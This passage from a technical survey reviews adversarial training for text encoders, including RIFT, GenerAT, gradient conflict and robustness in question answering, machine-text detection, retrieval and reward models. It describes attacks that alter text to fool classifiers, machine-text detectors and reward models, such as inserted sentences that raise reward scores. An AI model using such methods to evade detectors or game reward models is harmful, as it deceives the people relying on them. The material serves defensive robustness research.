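| MLM only | 42.6 | 88.5 | 92.0 |
| MLM with FreeLB | 42.7 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| MLM with ordinary adversarial training | 43.1 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| MLM with CreAT | 43.8 | 90.2 | 93.1 |

CreAT scored highest on all three, 1.1 to 1.7 points above MLM alone. Ordinary adversarial training, which had badly hurt performance on HellaSwag during fine-tuning, helped slightly when Wu and colleagues used it in pretraining. But most of the improvement on HellaSwag came from additional MLM training, which raised accuracy from 39.4% to 42.6% without any attack.

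Training CreAT and MLM for the same number of training steps gives CreAT more compute. With one attack step, CreAT needs three forward and two backward passes per update, compared with one of each for MLM, so MLM could have run for more than twice as many steps in the same time. Liu and colleagues' comparison at equal training time is fairer in this respect.

On the AdvGLUE development sets, BERT-base averaged 35.4% without extra pretraining, 36.4% after 100,000 more steps of MLM, and 39.1% after 100,000 steps with CreAT. Fine-tuning the original BERT with FreeLB gave 37.6%. For DeBERTa-large, pretraining with CreAT raised the test average from 59.1 to 61.1, but its RTE score fell from 78.9% to 72.0%.

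### RIFT and the forgetting of pretrained features

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, attribute part of the harm from adversarial training to forgetting. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can overwrite general knowledge of language from pretraining. They argue that adversarial fine-tuning overwrites more of it, because attacked texts differ from the pretraining text and training takes longer.

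Their method, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained encoder and minimises

$$L=-\log q(y\mid x)+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid\hat x)\big)+\alpha L_{\text{info}},$$

where $q$ gives the model's predicted probabilities. The altered input $\hat x$ mixes the embeddings of each word and its synonyms so as to change the prediction as much as possible. The first two terms make up the adversarial baseline, and the third is the loss against forgetting:

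$$L_{\text{info}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{c(\hat s_i,t_i)/0.2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{c(\hat s_i,t_j)/0.2}}.$$

Here $\hat s_i$ is the new encoder's vector for altered text $i$, $t_i$ is the frozen encoder's vector for the original, and $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after each passes through a small trained network. The published formula also subtracts a constant. The new encoder's vector must contain enough information to identify the matching original among $N$ texts with the same label. With four texts, a similarity of 0.8 for the right match and 0.4 for the others gives a loss of 0.34, while equal similarities give 1.39.

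All $N$ texts share a label so that the loss doesn't interfere with classification. If the program compared positive reviews with negative ones, the loss would spread all texts apart, while the classifier needs each class to stay together. When Dong and colleagues ignored the labels, BERT's robust accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.1 points on IMDb and by 0.9 to 2.2 points on SNLI.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under a genetic-algorithm attack, both in per cent. Two older methods for reducing forgetting act directly on the weights. One penalises their distance from the pretrained values, and the other, Mixout, randomly resets some weights to those values during training.

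| Training | BERT, IMDb | RoBERTa, IMDb | BERT, SNLI | RoBERTa, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.1 / 38.1 | 94.9 / 42.1 | 89.2 / 40.1 | 91.3 / 43.4 |
| Adversarial baseline | 74.6 / 74.8 | 80.1 / 70.3 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 87.1 / 82.6 |
| With distance penalty | 76.6 / 73.9 | 80.7 / 69.3 | 78.4 / 75.2 | 85.9 / 81.2 |
| With Mixout | 77.8 / 75.4 | 79.0 / 70.6 | 79.3 / 76.3 | 87.1 / 82.6 |
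| RIFT | 78.3 / 77.2 | 84.2 / 73.5 | 80.5 / 77.5 | 87.9 / 83.5 |

RIFT improves both clean accuracy and robustness over the adversarial baseline in every comparison, so the added loss doesn't raise robustness by lowering clean accuracy. But it recovers only 11% to 28% of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. On IMDb, BERT's clean accuracy is still almost 15 points lower with RIFT than with plain fine-tuning. If $L_{\text{info}}$ prevents most forgetting, then forgetting explains only a small part of the drop. Dong and colleagues also chose the settings and stopping point that gave the best robust accuracy, which probably made the drop in clean accuracy larger than necessary.

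Even the recovery of clean accuracy on IMDb is uncertain. The adversarial baseline has the same robust accuracies in the ablation as in the main results, but its clean accuracy is 78.1% instead of 74.6%, which would reduce RIFT's gain to 0.2 points. The gain in robustness is clearer. Robust accuracy rises from 74.8% to 77.2% as $\alpha$ increases from 0 to 0.1, then falls to 76.2% at 0.3. On SNLI, setting $\alpha$ to 0.7 raises clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

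### How to tell whether an encoder has forgotten

Dong and colleagues' direct evidence for forgetting is that the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights grows throughout adversarial fine-tuning and is larger when $\beta$ puts more emphasis on robustness. They call distance in weights an imperfect measure. Aghajanyan and colleagues point out a similar problem with distance between output vectors, which is that adding the same constant to every vector changes the distances from the originals but loses no information.

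Aghajanyan and colleagues instead measured how useful the encoder remained for other tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. The linear layers performed worst after ordinary fine-tuning, better after SMART and best after the group's random-noise methods. SMART is a form of adversarial training, so its reduced forgetting in this test seems to contradict Dong and colleagues. SMART's tiny perturbations and its drift term could account for the difference. Neither group ran this test on an encoder trained against strong word substitutions, which would show whether such training causes more forgetting.

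Fine-tuning can change the vectors and still preserve their information. RIFT lets the vectors change as long as the originals remain identifiable. The method proposed in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) also doesn't always require the fine-tuned vectors to stay close to the pretrained ones.

Sometimes the vectors themselves do have to stay the same. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that place pictures and matching captions close together, and other systems, such as image generators, use its text vectors directly. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, fine-tune the text encoder with

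$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{x_i'}\big\|h_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i)-h_\theta(x_i')\big\|^2,$$

where $x_i'$ differs from the caption $x_i$ by one character and $h_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original encoder. This single loss, which needs no labels, both resists the attack and prevents drift. The method, LEAF, tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position that moves the vector most and then tries 50 random characters there.

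LEAF raised accuracy on AG News under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random character changes raised it by only 9.9 points, about half the 18.7-point gain from the full search. On clean tasks, by contrast, random noise was enough to match SMART.

Clean performance depended on which edits the training allowed. When the attack could turn one English word into another, accuracy at recognising images from text labels fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Most of this drop disappeared when Abad Rocamora and colleagues excluded such edits. A loss that holds the vectors fixed does harm when the edit changes the text's meaning.

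## How added objectives can slow or disturb adversarial training

GenerAT trains one encoder with both a detection loss and a consistency loss. The detection loss falls when replaced tokens can be identified from their vectors, and the consistency loss falls when the classifier's prediction stays the same despite the replacements. These goals are compatible, since one concerns token vectors and the other a prediction. But both losses change the same weights, so they may still interfere with each other.

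### Room for both kinds of information

Suppose the encoder turns each text into two numbers. The first is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The second is 1 if the text contains a replaced word and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier uses only the first number and the detector only the second. Replacing a word in a positive review then turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, which changes the detector's output but not the classifier's, so both losses can reach their minimum.

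Now suppose there is only one number, $h$. The classifier answers "positive" if $h$ is above 0, and the detector answers "replaced" if $h$ is above a threshold $c$. For a positive review without replacements, $h$ must be above 0 but not above $c$, so $c$ must be positive. For a negative review with a replaced word, $h$ must be above $c$ but below 0, so $c$ must be negative. No threshold works for both reviews, and reversing the detector's direction doesn't help.

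A more flexible detector could distinguish altered texts from originals using one number, $h$. If originals have $h=\pm1$ and altered texts have $h=\pm2$, the detector can check whether $|h|$ exceeds 1.5. But if the probability of "positive" rises smoothly with $h$, the original and altered versions of a text will get different probabilities. With the usual logistic function, the probability is 73% at $h=1$ and 88% at $h=2$, which gives a consistency loss of 0.15.

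Real encoders have far more room. DeBERTaV3-large, GenerAT's backbone, represents each token with 1,024 numbers, and even the xsmall version uses 384. But the weights that compute these numbers are also limited. Clark and colleagues got the best results from ELECTRA when the generator was a quarter to half the size of the discriminator. They suspect that a stronger generator makes the discriminator use many of its weights to model the generator instead of the language.

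The choice of vectors for the classifier also matters. When He and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 on GLUE, the classifier used only the vector of a special token at the start of the text. RTD training never replaces that token, so its vector never has to encode whether it was replaced. If the classifier instead averages the vectors of all tokens, as many retrieval models do, the average includes the information about replacements, which the classifier has to learn to ignore.

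Detection could even help the classifier, because later layers can give less weight to a word that earlier layers have flagged as suspicious. In Zhao and Mao's examples, GenerAT's detector gives most tokens some chance of having been changed, but gives the highest chance to those that were. These examples and GenerAT's positive ablation result suggest that a large encoder can keep information about replacements without basing its prediction on them.

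### When a training step raises one of the losses

Two losses that a network can satisfy together may still slow each other down along the way. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the shared weights and $g_D$ the gradient of the detection loss. Suppose their lengths are 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3. Their dot product is then $1\times2\times(-0.3)=-0.6$. A small step of size $\alpha$ on the summed loss, with weight $\lambda$ on detection, changes the adversarial loss by about

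$$-\alpha\,g_A\cdot(g_A+\lambda g_D)=-\alpha\,(1-0.6\lambda).$$

The adversarial loss stops falling at $\lambda=1/0.6=1.67$ and rises at any higher weight. The table gives the change in each unweighted loss, in units of $\alpha$.

| Detection weight $\lambda$ | Adversarial loss | Detection loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −3.4 |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | −5.4 |
| 1.67 | 0 | −6.1 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −7.4 |

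At a weight of 1.5, the adversarial loss still falls, but ten times as slowly as without the detection loss. In general, the critical weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\|g_A\|}{\|g_D\|\,|\cos\phi|},$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the adversarial gradient had length 2 and the detection gradient length 1, the critical weight would be 6.67. The same weight can therefore be harmless at one point in training and harmful at another, as the gradients change length. GenerAT uses a detection weight of 1.5, but without the lengths and angles of its gradients there is no way to tell how close this is to the critical value.

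Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if their cosine similarity is negative. They stress that conflict alone does no harm, because a small enough step using the summed gradient still lowers the total loss. They expect trouble when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and curvature is high, so that the gradients change quickly along the step. An estimate based only on the gradients at the start of the step then overstates the improvement in the loss with the larger gradient and understates the damage to the other.

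In the example, curvature can make the adversarial loss rise even when the weight is well below 1.67. With $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the estimated fall in the loss is 0.04. The squared length of the summed gradient is $1+4-1.2=3.8$, so a curvature of $c$ in the direction of the step adds $\tfrac12\times0.1^2\times3.8\,c=0.019c$ to the loss. The loss therefore rises if $c$ is above about 2.1.

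*PiKE* (2025), a method for mixing training data from several tasks, defines conflict differently, by comparing each task's gradient with the overall gradient instead of with another task's. By that definition, the example has no conflict at $\lambda=1$, because the adversarial loss still falls, but has one at $\lambda=2$. *PiKE* reports that conflicts are common in vision models and small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training, where the gradients are mostly aligned or close to perpendicular. It isn't clear which group the encoders in adversarial fine-tuning resemble. They are small by current standards, but the fine-tuning combines different losses on the same text instead of mixing data from several tasks.

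### MLM and RTD with shared embeddings

The most direct evidence of interference in text encoders comes from pretraining. ELECTRA's generator and discriminator share one table of token embeddings, and He et al. argue that their losses pull those embeddings in opposite directions. The generator's MLM loss moves the embeddings of similar words together, because words such as "thin" and "weak" can fill the same blanks. The discriminator's RTD loss moves them apart, because the discriminator must detect when one has replaced the other. They say that training can still converge with a small learning rate or gradient clipping, but that it is inefficient.

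To test this, they pretrained three versions of DeBERTaV3-base for 125,000 steps each. One shared the embeddings as ELECTRA does, and another gave each network its own table. The third used their new method, gradient-disentangled embedding sharing, in which the discriminator's embeddings are

$$E_D=\text{sg}(E_G)+E_\Delta.$$

Here $E_G$ is the generator's embedding table, $E_\Delta$ is a table of corrections that starts at zero, and sg (stop-gradient) means the program treats $E_G$ as a constant when it backpropagates the RTD loss. At each step, the MLM loss updates $E_G$, and then the RTD loss updates only $E_\Delta$. Suppose one number in the generator's embedding of "thin" is 0.40. If the RTD loss changes the correction from 0 to −0.05, the discriminator uses 0.35, while the generator still uses 0.40. If MLM then raises the generator's value to 0.42, the discriminator's rises to 0.37.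 The discriminator therefore benefits from what MLM learns, but RTD can't disturb the generator. After pretraining, the program adds the two tables and saves the sum for fine-tuning.

The table gives accuracy on the two MNLI development sets and F1 on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test in which some questions have no answer. The first row shows an earlier DeBERTa that used only MLM.

| Pretraining | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | SQuAD 2.0 |
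|---|---|---|---|
| MLM only | 86.3 | 86.2 | 82.5 |
| RTD, shared embeddings | 88.8 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| RTD, separate embeddings | 88.3 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| RTD, gradient-disentangled | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.2 |

The generator's MLM loss fell faster with separate or gradient-disentangled embeddings than with shared ones, which is good evidence that RTD slows MLM. He and colleagues plot only the generator's loss, so the curves don't show whether MLM also slows RTD, which matters more for the encoder that developers keep. The version with separate embeddings scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower after fine-tuning than the shared one, even though it converged faster.

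He and colleagues also compared the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. With separate tables, it was 0.45 for the generator and 0.02 for the discriminator. With one shared table, it was 0.02, as if RTD had determined the result. They take a higher value as a sign that the embeddings capture meaning better, but the average covers all pairs of words in a sample of the vocabulary, most of which are unrelated. Adding the same vector to every embedding would also raise it. The measurement shows that the two losses lead to different embeddings, but not that either set is better.

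The conflict seems to do modest harm. Replacing MLM with RTD raised accuracy on the matched MNLI set by 2.5 points even with shared embeddings, and disentangling the gradients added another 0.5. Clark and colleagues had already found that sharing helps on balance. With equally large networks, ELECTRA scored 83.6 on GLUE with nothing shared, 84.3 with shared token embeddings, and 84.4 with all transformer weights shared, where a single network learned both MLM and RTD.

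### ModernELECTRA's alternative to MLM

Shtopko and colleagues describe a conflict between RTD and MLM at individual positions. If the generator has replaced "thin" with "weak", RTD requires the discriminator's vector at that position to show that "weak" doesn't belong there, while MLM requires the same vector to identify the missing word, "thin". MLM also requires mask symbols in the input, which RTD's input doesn't contain.

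They still wanted the discriminator to learn something like MLM, to make up for RTD's weakness in retrieval. Their substitute, boundary-window reconstruction, predicts each word from the vectors of two other tokens. For each position $i$, the program picks a random window of 3 to 12 tokens with $i$ strictly inside it. It then mixes the last-layer vectors at the left and right ends, $h_l$ and $h_r$:

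$$b_i=\text{LN}\big((1-a)\,h_l+a\,h_r\big),\qquad a=\frac{i-l}{r-l},$$

where LN rescales the result. A small network predicts the original word from $b_i$. In "the plot was thin but the acting saved it", the window for "thin" might run from "was" to "acting". "Thin" is one of four steps along, so $a=0.25$ and the mixture is three quarters "was" and one quarter "acting". The correct answer is "thin" even if the discriminator's input contains "weak". The vector at the replaced position is free to signal the replacement, while its neighbours carry the information about the word.

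The total loss is $L_{\text{RTD}}+0.003\,L_{\text{win}}$. The weight on $L_{\text{win}}$ is tiny partly because predicting one of 128,100 tokens produces a much larger loss than making a yes-or-no prediction. Random guessing would give a window loss of about 11.8, which adds 0.035 to the total after weighting, while a detector that guesses with equal probabilities would add 0.69.

The new task reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Shtopko and colleagues report that a larger weight lowered GLUE scores but improved results on embedding tasks such as retrieval, and that a smaller weight had the opposite effect. They also found that the task was too easy with very short windows and too hard with very long ones, and that a single fixed width worked badly at other distances. They give no figures for these comparisons.

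They also did not train the same model without the window loss, which they say was beyond their budget. Their 31-million-parameter English encoder scores 86.0 on GLUE and 38.6 on retrieval, while Ettin, an MLM encoder of similar size, scores 83.5 and 39.7. Their encoder therefore avoids the very low retrieval scores of earlier RTD encoders. But it also differs from them in its training data, generator and training schedule, so the contribution of the window loss remains uncertain.

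### Interference during adversarial training

A limited search found no study that plots the convergence of adversarial fine-tuning with and without RTD or a similar detection loss, so the claim that detection slows convergence in that setting is an inference from pretraining. GenerAT's ablation compares only final accuracies, so it shows that detection can improve accuracy but not how it affects convergence speed.

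GenerAT's fine-tuning loss contains no MLM term, so the conflict in DeBERTaV3's pretraining can't occur there, which also weakens the inference. Fine-tuning could cause a different problem, because it changes the embeddings that GenerAT's generator shares with the classifier, and no MLM loss keeps them suited to the generator. If the replacements became less plausible as a result, detecting them would become too easy to teach the encoder much. Zhao and Mao mention one measure to make training more stable, normalising the embeddings before perturbing them.

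The direct evidence on consistency losses comes only from images. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained image classifiers on clean and attacked images, with an added loss that penalized differences between the internal vectors for the two versions of each image. The cosine between the gradients of this loss and the classification loss stayed near zero, and the gradients had opposite signs for more than 40% of the weights. Waseda et al. see this as a sign of poor convergence. But unrelated gradients would also have a cosine near zero, and opposite signs for about half of the weights, so these figures suggest that the losses were mostly unrelated rather than strongly opposed.

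Waseda and colleagues' explanation of where conflict arises is more convincing. Training can reduce a loss on the difference between $z$ and $z'$ by moving the attacked picture's vector towards the clean one, which repairs the attacked vector, or by moving the clean vector towards the attacked one, which damages the clean vector. When they kept only the gradient that moves the clean vector, the conflict with classification became strong. When they blocked that gradient and kept the other, the cosine rose from near zero to between 0.31 and 0.68.

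The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack, a standard set of image attacks. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using averages over a batch of images. Split normalisation is a version of it that keeps separate averages for clean and attacked images.

| Images and network | Basic method | Stopped gradient | Split normalisation | Both |
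|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.93 / 46.50 | 82.47 / 45.21 | 84.35 / 47.96 | 85.51 / 49.30 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.25 / 41.17 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 88.27 / 47.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 67.04 / 22.25 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 61.70 / 20.72 | 61.82 / 19.76 | 62.72 / 24.32 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

Stopping the gradient reduced gradient conflict in all four cases, but on its own it improved both clean and robust accuracy in only two, so reducing conflict does not always improve both. It helped more when combined with split normalisation, where it raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 5.2 points and changed robust accuracy by −0.2 to +1.3 points. Transformers normalise each token separately instead of using batch averages, so only the stopped gradient applies directly to text encoders.

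GenerAT's consistency loss also works in both directions, moving each prediction toward the other. In the earlier example, the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 95% for the original sentence and 70% for the altered one. The derivative of a loss with respect to a prediction's log-odds measures how strongly the loss pushes that prediction. The task loss raises the log-odds for the original sentence with a strength of only 0.05. The consistency loss, at GenerAT's weight of 4, lowers them with a strength of 1.40 and raises the log-odds for the altered sentence with a strength of 2.76. Treating the prediction for the original sentence as a constant in the consistency loss would remove the 1.40 and keep the 2.76. Both predictions come from the same weights, so the actual effect on the original sentence may be much smaller. Waseda and colleagues report that a one-way version of TRADES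 improved both clean and robust accuracy on images, so this change is worth testing in GenerAT.

Adversarial fine-tuning with an added loss can fail to converge because the gradients of the two losses conflict, or because the attack is strong enough to make the classifier collapse even without the added loss. Recording the adversarial loss with and without the added loss, along with the cosine between the two losses' gradients, would help distinguish these causes.

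### Weights, separate components and stages

Adjusting the loss weights is the simplest remedy. Clark and colleagues tried weights of 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for ELECTRA's detection loss and chose 50. A yes-or-no loss is usually much smaller than the loss for choosing among 30,000 tokens, so the high weight doesn't mean that detection dominates. Weights can also change during training. Waseda and colleagues set the weight of the adversarial loss to the clean training accuracy of the previous epoch, and the weight of the clean loss to the remainder, so at 90% accuracy the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Compared with equal weights of 1, this raised their WideResNet's robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.17% to 52.72% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.39% to 90.81%.

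Yu and colleagues propose gradient surgery, which removes from each conflicting gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example with lengths 1 and 2, it replaces $g_A$ with $g_A+0.15g_D$ and $g_D$ with $g_D+0.6g_A$. The adversarial loss then falls by $0.91\alpha$ instead of $0.4\alpha$, and the detection loss by $3.64\alpha$ instead of $3.4\alpha$. Part of the gain comes from the step being 22% longer. Yu and colleagues prove that surgery lowers the total loss more than an ordinary step if the conflict, the difference in length, the curvature and the learning rate are all large enough. With a cosine of −0.3, one gradient would have to be at least 6.5 times as long as the other, so the proof doesn't cover this example.

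Yu and colleagues report large gains on image tasks and in reinforcement learning, but they did not test adversarial training of text encoders. *Recon* (2023) found that such methods reduce the number of gradient conflicts only slightly and sometimes increase it. It proposes finding the weights where gradients conflict most and giving each task a separate copy. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) also changes the direction of the update, because following the average gradient can worsen performance on an individual task.

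Giving each objective its own output layer doesn't prevent the objectives from conflicting in the encoder they share. GenerAT has separate small networks for classification and detection, but both losses update the shared layers. Clark and colleagues gave ELECTRA an extra output layer to predict whether an input contained any replacements, leaving 20% of inputs unaltered for this purpose, and scores on downstream tasks fell slightly. Waseda and colleagues had better results with a small network between the clean and attacked vectors in a consistency loss. It predicts the clean vector from the attacked one, so the two no longer have to be identical. On CIFAR-10, adding it to the stopped gradient and split normalisation raised clean accuracy from 85.51% to 87.23% without changing robust accuracy.

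Keeping the objectives completely separate prevents them from conflicting, as in RTD-Guard, where Zhu and colleagues use a second encoder for detection. But the classifier then learns nothing from detection. Separate embeddings had a similar drawback in DeBERTaV3, where partial sharing with a stopped gradient worked better.

Training in stages applies the losses at different times. Clark and colleagues first trained ELECTRA's generator, copied its weights into the discriminator and then trained the discriminator alone. Downstream scores rose notably after the switch but never exceeded those from joint training. Clark and colleagues think joint training works well because the generator starts weak and improves gradually, which makes the detection task harder as the discriminator learns.

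Shtopko and colleagues reproduce this gradual increase with a frozen generator by lowering the temperature of its predictions from 1.5 to 0.9 over the main phase of training. The higher temperature makes early replacements more random and therefore easier to detect. For example, if the generator prefers one word to another by 80% to 20% at a temperature of 1, the split is about 72 to 28 at 1.5 and 82 to 18 at 0.9. Shtopko and colleagues don't compare this schedule with a fixed temperature.

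CLINE is the closest test of separating an added objective from adversarial training. It uses its detection loss only in pretraining and FreeLB in fine-tuning, so no update combines the two. The gains from the two stages roughly added up. Nobody appears to have compared this arrangement with applying both losses at once during fine-tuning.

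## Results across pretrained models, sizes and applications

A larger encoder might be both accurate and robust, in which case the trade-off would mainly affect small models. GenerAT's results for a small and a large backbone couldn't settle this, and PGD's effect varied between backbones in Wang and Lin's benchmark. Tests in question answering, search and text filtering add some evidence on model size and show the practical effects of lost accuracy.

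### Two sizes of ELECTRA on question answering

*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) compares ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) with ELECTRA-base (110 million) on SQuAD 1.1 and on AddSent, an adversarial version with distracting sentences. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one. In the last row, the adversarial part of the mix also includes new kinds of distracting sentence.

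| Training | Small, SQuAD | Small, AddSent | Base, SQuAD | Base, AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 78.16 | 53.99 | 85.46 | 68.90 |
| 80% SQuAD, 20% AddSent | 62.85 | 66.57 | 89.97 | 88.43 |
| The same with new distractors | 66.60 | 63.48 | 87.92 | 86.12 |

With the 80–20 mix, ELECTRA-small lost 15 points on clean questions, while ELECTRA-base improved on both tests. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the small model lacks the capacity to learn both kinds of question and that a larger model removes the trade-off.

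The training data make this conclusion doubtful. The mix for ELECTRA-base contains 10,570 SQuAD questions, which is the size of the SQuAD 1.1 development set, whereas the ordinary training set has about 88,000. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh measure clean accuracy on the development set, and AddSent's adversarial questions are based on it. If the 10,570 questions are the development set, the model was trained on the questions used to measure its clean accuracy.

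Holding out some of the AddSent questions would not solve the problem. Training probably used half of AddSent's 3,560 questions and testing the other half, because fifteen of the sixteen AddSent scores in the paper correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,780. But the clean part of the training mix could include the original version of a held-out question, with the same passage and answer. A model that has memorized the answer "1889" from the original can give it again without having learned to ignore the distracting sentence.

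Larger models generally memorise training examples more easily, so leaked test questions, like extra capacity, could explain why ELECTRA-base improved on both tests and ELECTRA-small did not. These results therefore don't show that greater size lets a model gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. Showing that would require repeating the experiment with separate training and test questions.

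ELECTRA-small's loss of clean accuracy is also hard to interpret. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh say they started from the pretrained model for ELECTRA-base, rather than the version already fine-tuned on SQuAD. If they did the same for ELECTRA-small, its adversarial version was trained on at most about 13,000 questions, compared with 88,000 for its ordinary version. The smaller training set could then explain much of the 15-point drop.

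The same problem affects their test of different mixes of clean and adversarial questions. With equal shares of each, ELECTRA-small scored only 44.87% on SQuAD and 45.62% on AddSent. If the number of adversarial questions stayed at 1,780, the equal mix had 3,560 questions and the 80–20 mix had 8,900, so the equal mix's lower scores may come from less data rather than from too high a share of adversarial questions.

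Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also tested an auxiliary objective on ELECTRA-base. It compares the model's score for the correct answer, $S_c$, with its scores $S_i$ for up to five other names, dates or places of the same type in the passage:

$$L=0.5\,L_{\text{QA}}-0.5\,\log\frac{e^{S_c}}{e^{S_c}+\sum_i e^{S_i}}.$$

With the 80–20 mix, the version with the added loss improved from 88.43% to 89.89% accuracy on AddSent (26 more correct answers out of 1,780) and from 89.97% to 90.73% on SQuAD. The added loss didn't appear to harm training. But this version also had 20% more training examples and gave extra weight to questions with many names and dates, so the loss may not have caused the gains.

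### Detectors of machine-written text

In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual encoder, to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. Their method, GREATER, trains an attacker alongside the detector. The attacker uses a second encoder to find the most important tokens in a machine-written text, perturbs their embeddings and converts the result back into words. It replaces tokens one at a time until the detector classifies the text as human-written, then undoes any unnecessary replacements. The detector trains on both the original and altered texts, correctly labelled.

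The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Random deletion" refers to CERT-ED, which trains the detector on texts with some words removed at random. The average covers all the attacks in the comparison, from typing errors to translated words.

| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | TA-VAT | Random deletion | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.29 | 94.02 | 11.07 | 6.11 |
| A2T | 45.47 | 54.64 | 6.24 | 5.09 |
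| Paraphrasing | 70.58 | 65.90 | 32.10 | 3.45 |
| GREATER's own attacker | 96.58 | 85.02 | 62.17 | 46.08 |
| Average | 45.20 | 48.33 | 15.67 | 5.53 |

GREATER was the most robust in every row, though its own attacker still succeeded almost half the time. TA-VAT, which perturbs embeddings without converting them back into words, made TextFooler and A2T more successful. Random deletion, which doesn't search for harmful changes, provided most of the protection against those two attacks.

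Training the attacker and the detector together also made the detector harder to fool with paraphrasing. When Li and colleagues trained the detector on a fixed set of altered texts, paraphrasing still succeeded 34.08% of the time after six epochs, compared with 3.45% when the attacker kept learning.

The effect on clean accuracy is much less certain. All the attacks alter machine-written texts, and the success rate is the share of these texts that pass as human. Attacks on a detector that labelled every text machine-written would have a 0% success rate, but the detector would be useless. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered English text or how often the detector mistakes human writing for machine output.

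GREATER raised the detector's accuracy from 68.30% to 72.86% in German and from 56.01% to 66.24% in Urdu, apparently on unaltered texts. This suggests that the detector didn't become robust merely by calling more texts machine-written, but the proportion of human texts in these tests is unknown. Random deletion lowered accuracy to 55.60% in German but raised it to 66.60% in Urdu, so a defence's effect on clean accuracy can depend on the language. *Learning from Dictionary* (2026) extends adversarial training to languages for which the detector has no training data, using an attacker that swaps words for dictionary translations.

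Li and colleagues also trained GREATER on other backbones. The table gives the success rate (%) of paraphrasing before and after this training.

| Backbone | Base size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 63.58 → 35.62 | 97.14 → 43.40 |
| DeBERTa | 22.95 → 4.10 | 51.72 → 10.25 |
| RoBERTa | 81.88 → 15.32 | 30.21 → 5.38 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 70.58 → 3.45 | 81.99 → 1.73 |

GREATER made all eight models more robust, but size had no consistent effect. Without GREATER, the large version was easier to attack in three of the four families. With it, the large version was more robust for RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa and less robust for ALBERT and DeBERTa. There are no clean accuracies for these models, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger encoders lose less clean accuracy when they become more robust.

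### Search and reward models

The study by Tamber and colleagues, whose PGD results for a retriever appear in an earlier section, covers three kinds of model that give texts a score:

- **Retriever:** a BERT-base encoder turns queries and passages into vectors separately, and passages with vectors similar to the query's rank highest.
- **Reranker:** Qwen3-0.6B, a small generative model with an added scoring layer, reads the query and a passage together and reorders the retriever's top 100 results.
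- **Reward model:** Llama-3.2-3B, also with a scoring layer, rates a chatbot's answers. Developers use such ratings to train chatbots.

Only the retriever is a text encoder of the kind discussed so far. Tamber and colleagues trained each model against four kinds of attack: random typos and word edits, gradient-guided token swaps, PGD, and inserted text. They also tested the models against paraphrases and a combination of the four attacks.

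Each entry in the table has three numbers. The first is performance on clean data, measured by ranking quality for the retriever and reranker and by agreement with human preferences for the reward model. The second is the average number of typos and word edits an attacker needed, with a maximum of 512. The third is the percentage of cases in which inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text raised its score.

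| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.0 / 63 / 31.2 | 61.5 / 122 / 21.1 | 63.3 / 98 / 2.3 |
| Typos and word edits | 57.4 / 161 / 29.5 | 62.1 / 270 / 23.0 | 63.0 / 256 / 1.8 |
| Guided token swaps | 56.8 / 66 / 30.2 | 61.5 / 202 / 21.8 | 63.2 / 226 / 2.0 |
| PGD | 58.1 / 80 / 28.2 | 62.2 / 168 / 20.1 | 63.3 / 148 / 2.0 |
| Inserted text | 57.0 / 64 / 10.2 | 61.9 / 112 / 0.2 | 63.4 / 163 / 0.03 |
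| Paraphrases | 57.3 / 62 / 29.6 | 62.3 / 114 / 21.1 | 62.7 / 128 / 2.2 |
| Combination | 57.7 / 163 / 10.4 | 62.4 / 273 / 0.3 | 62.9 / 276 / 0.03 |

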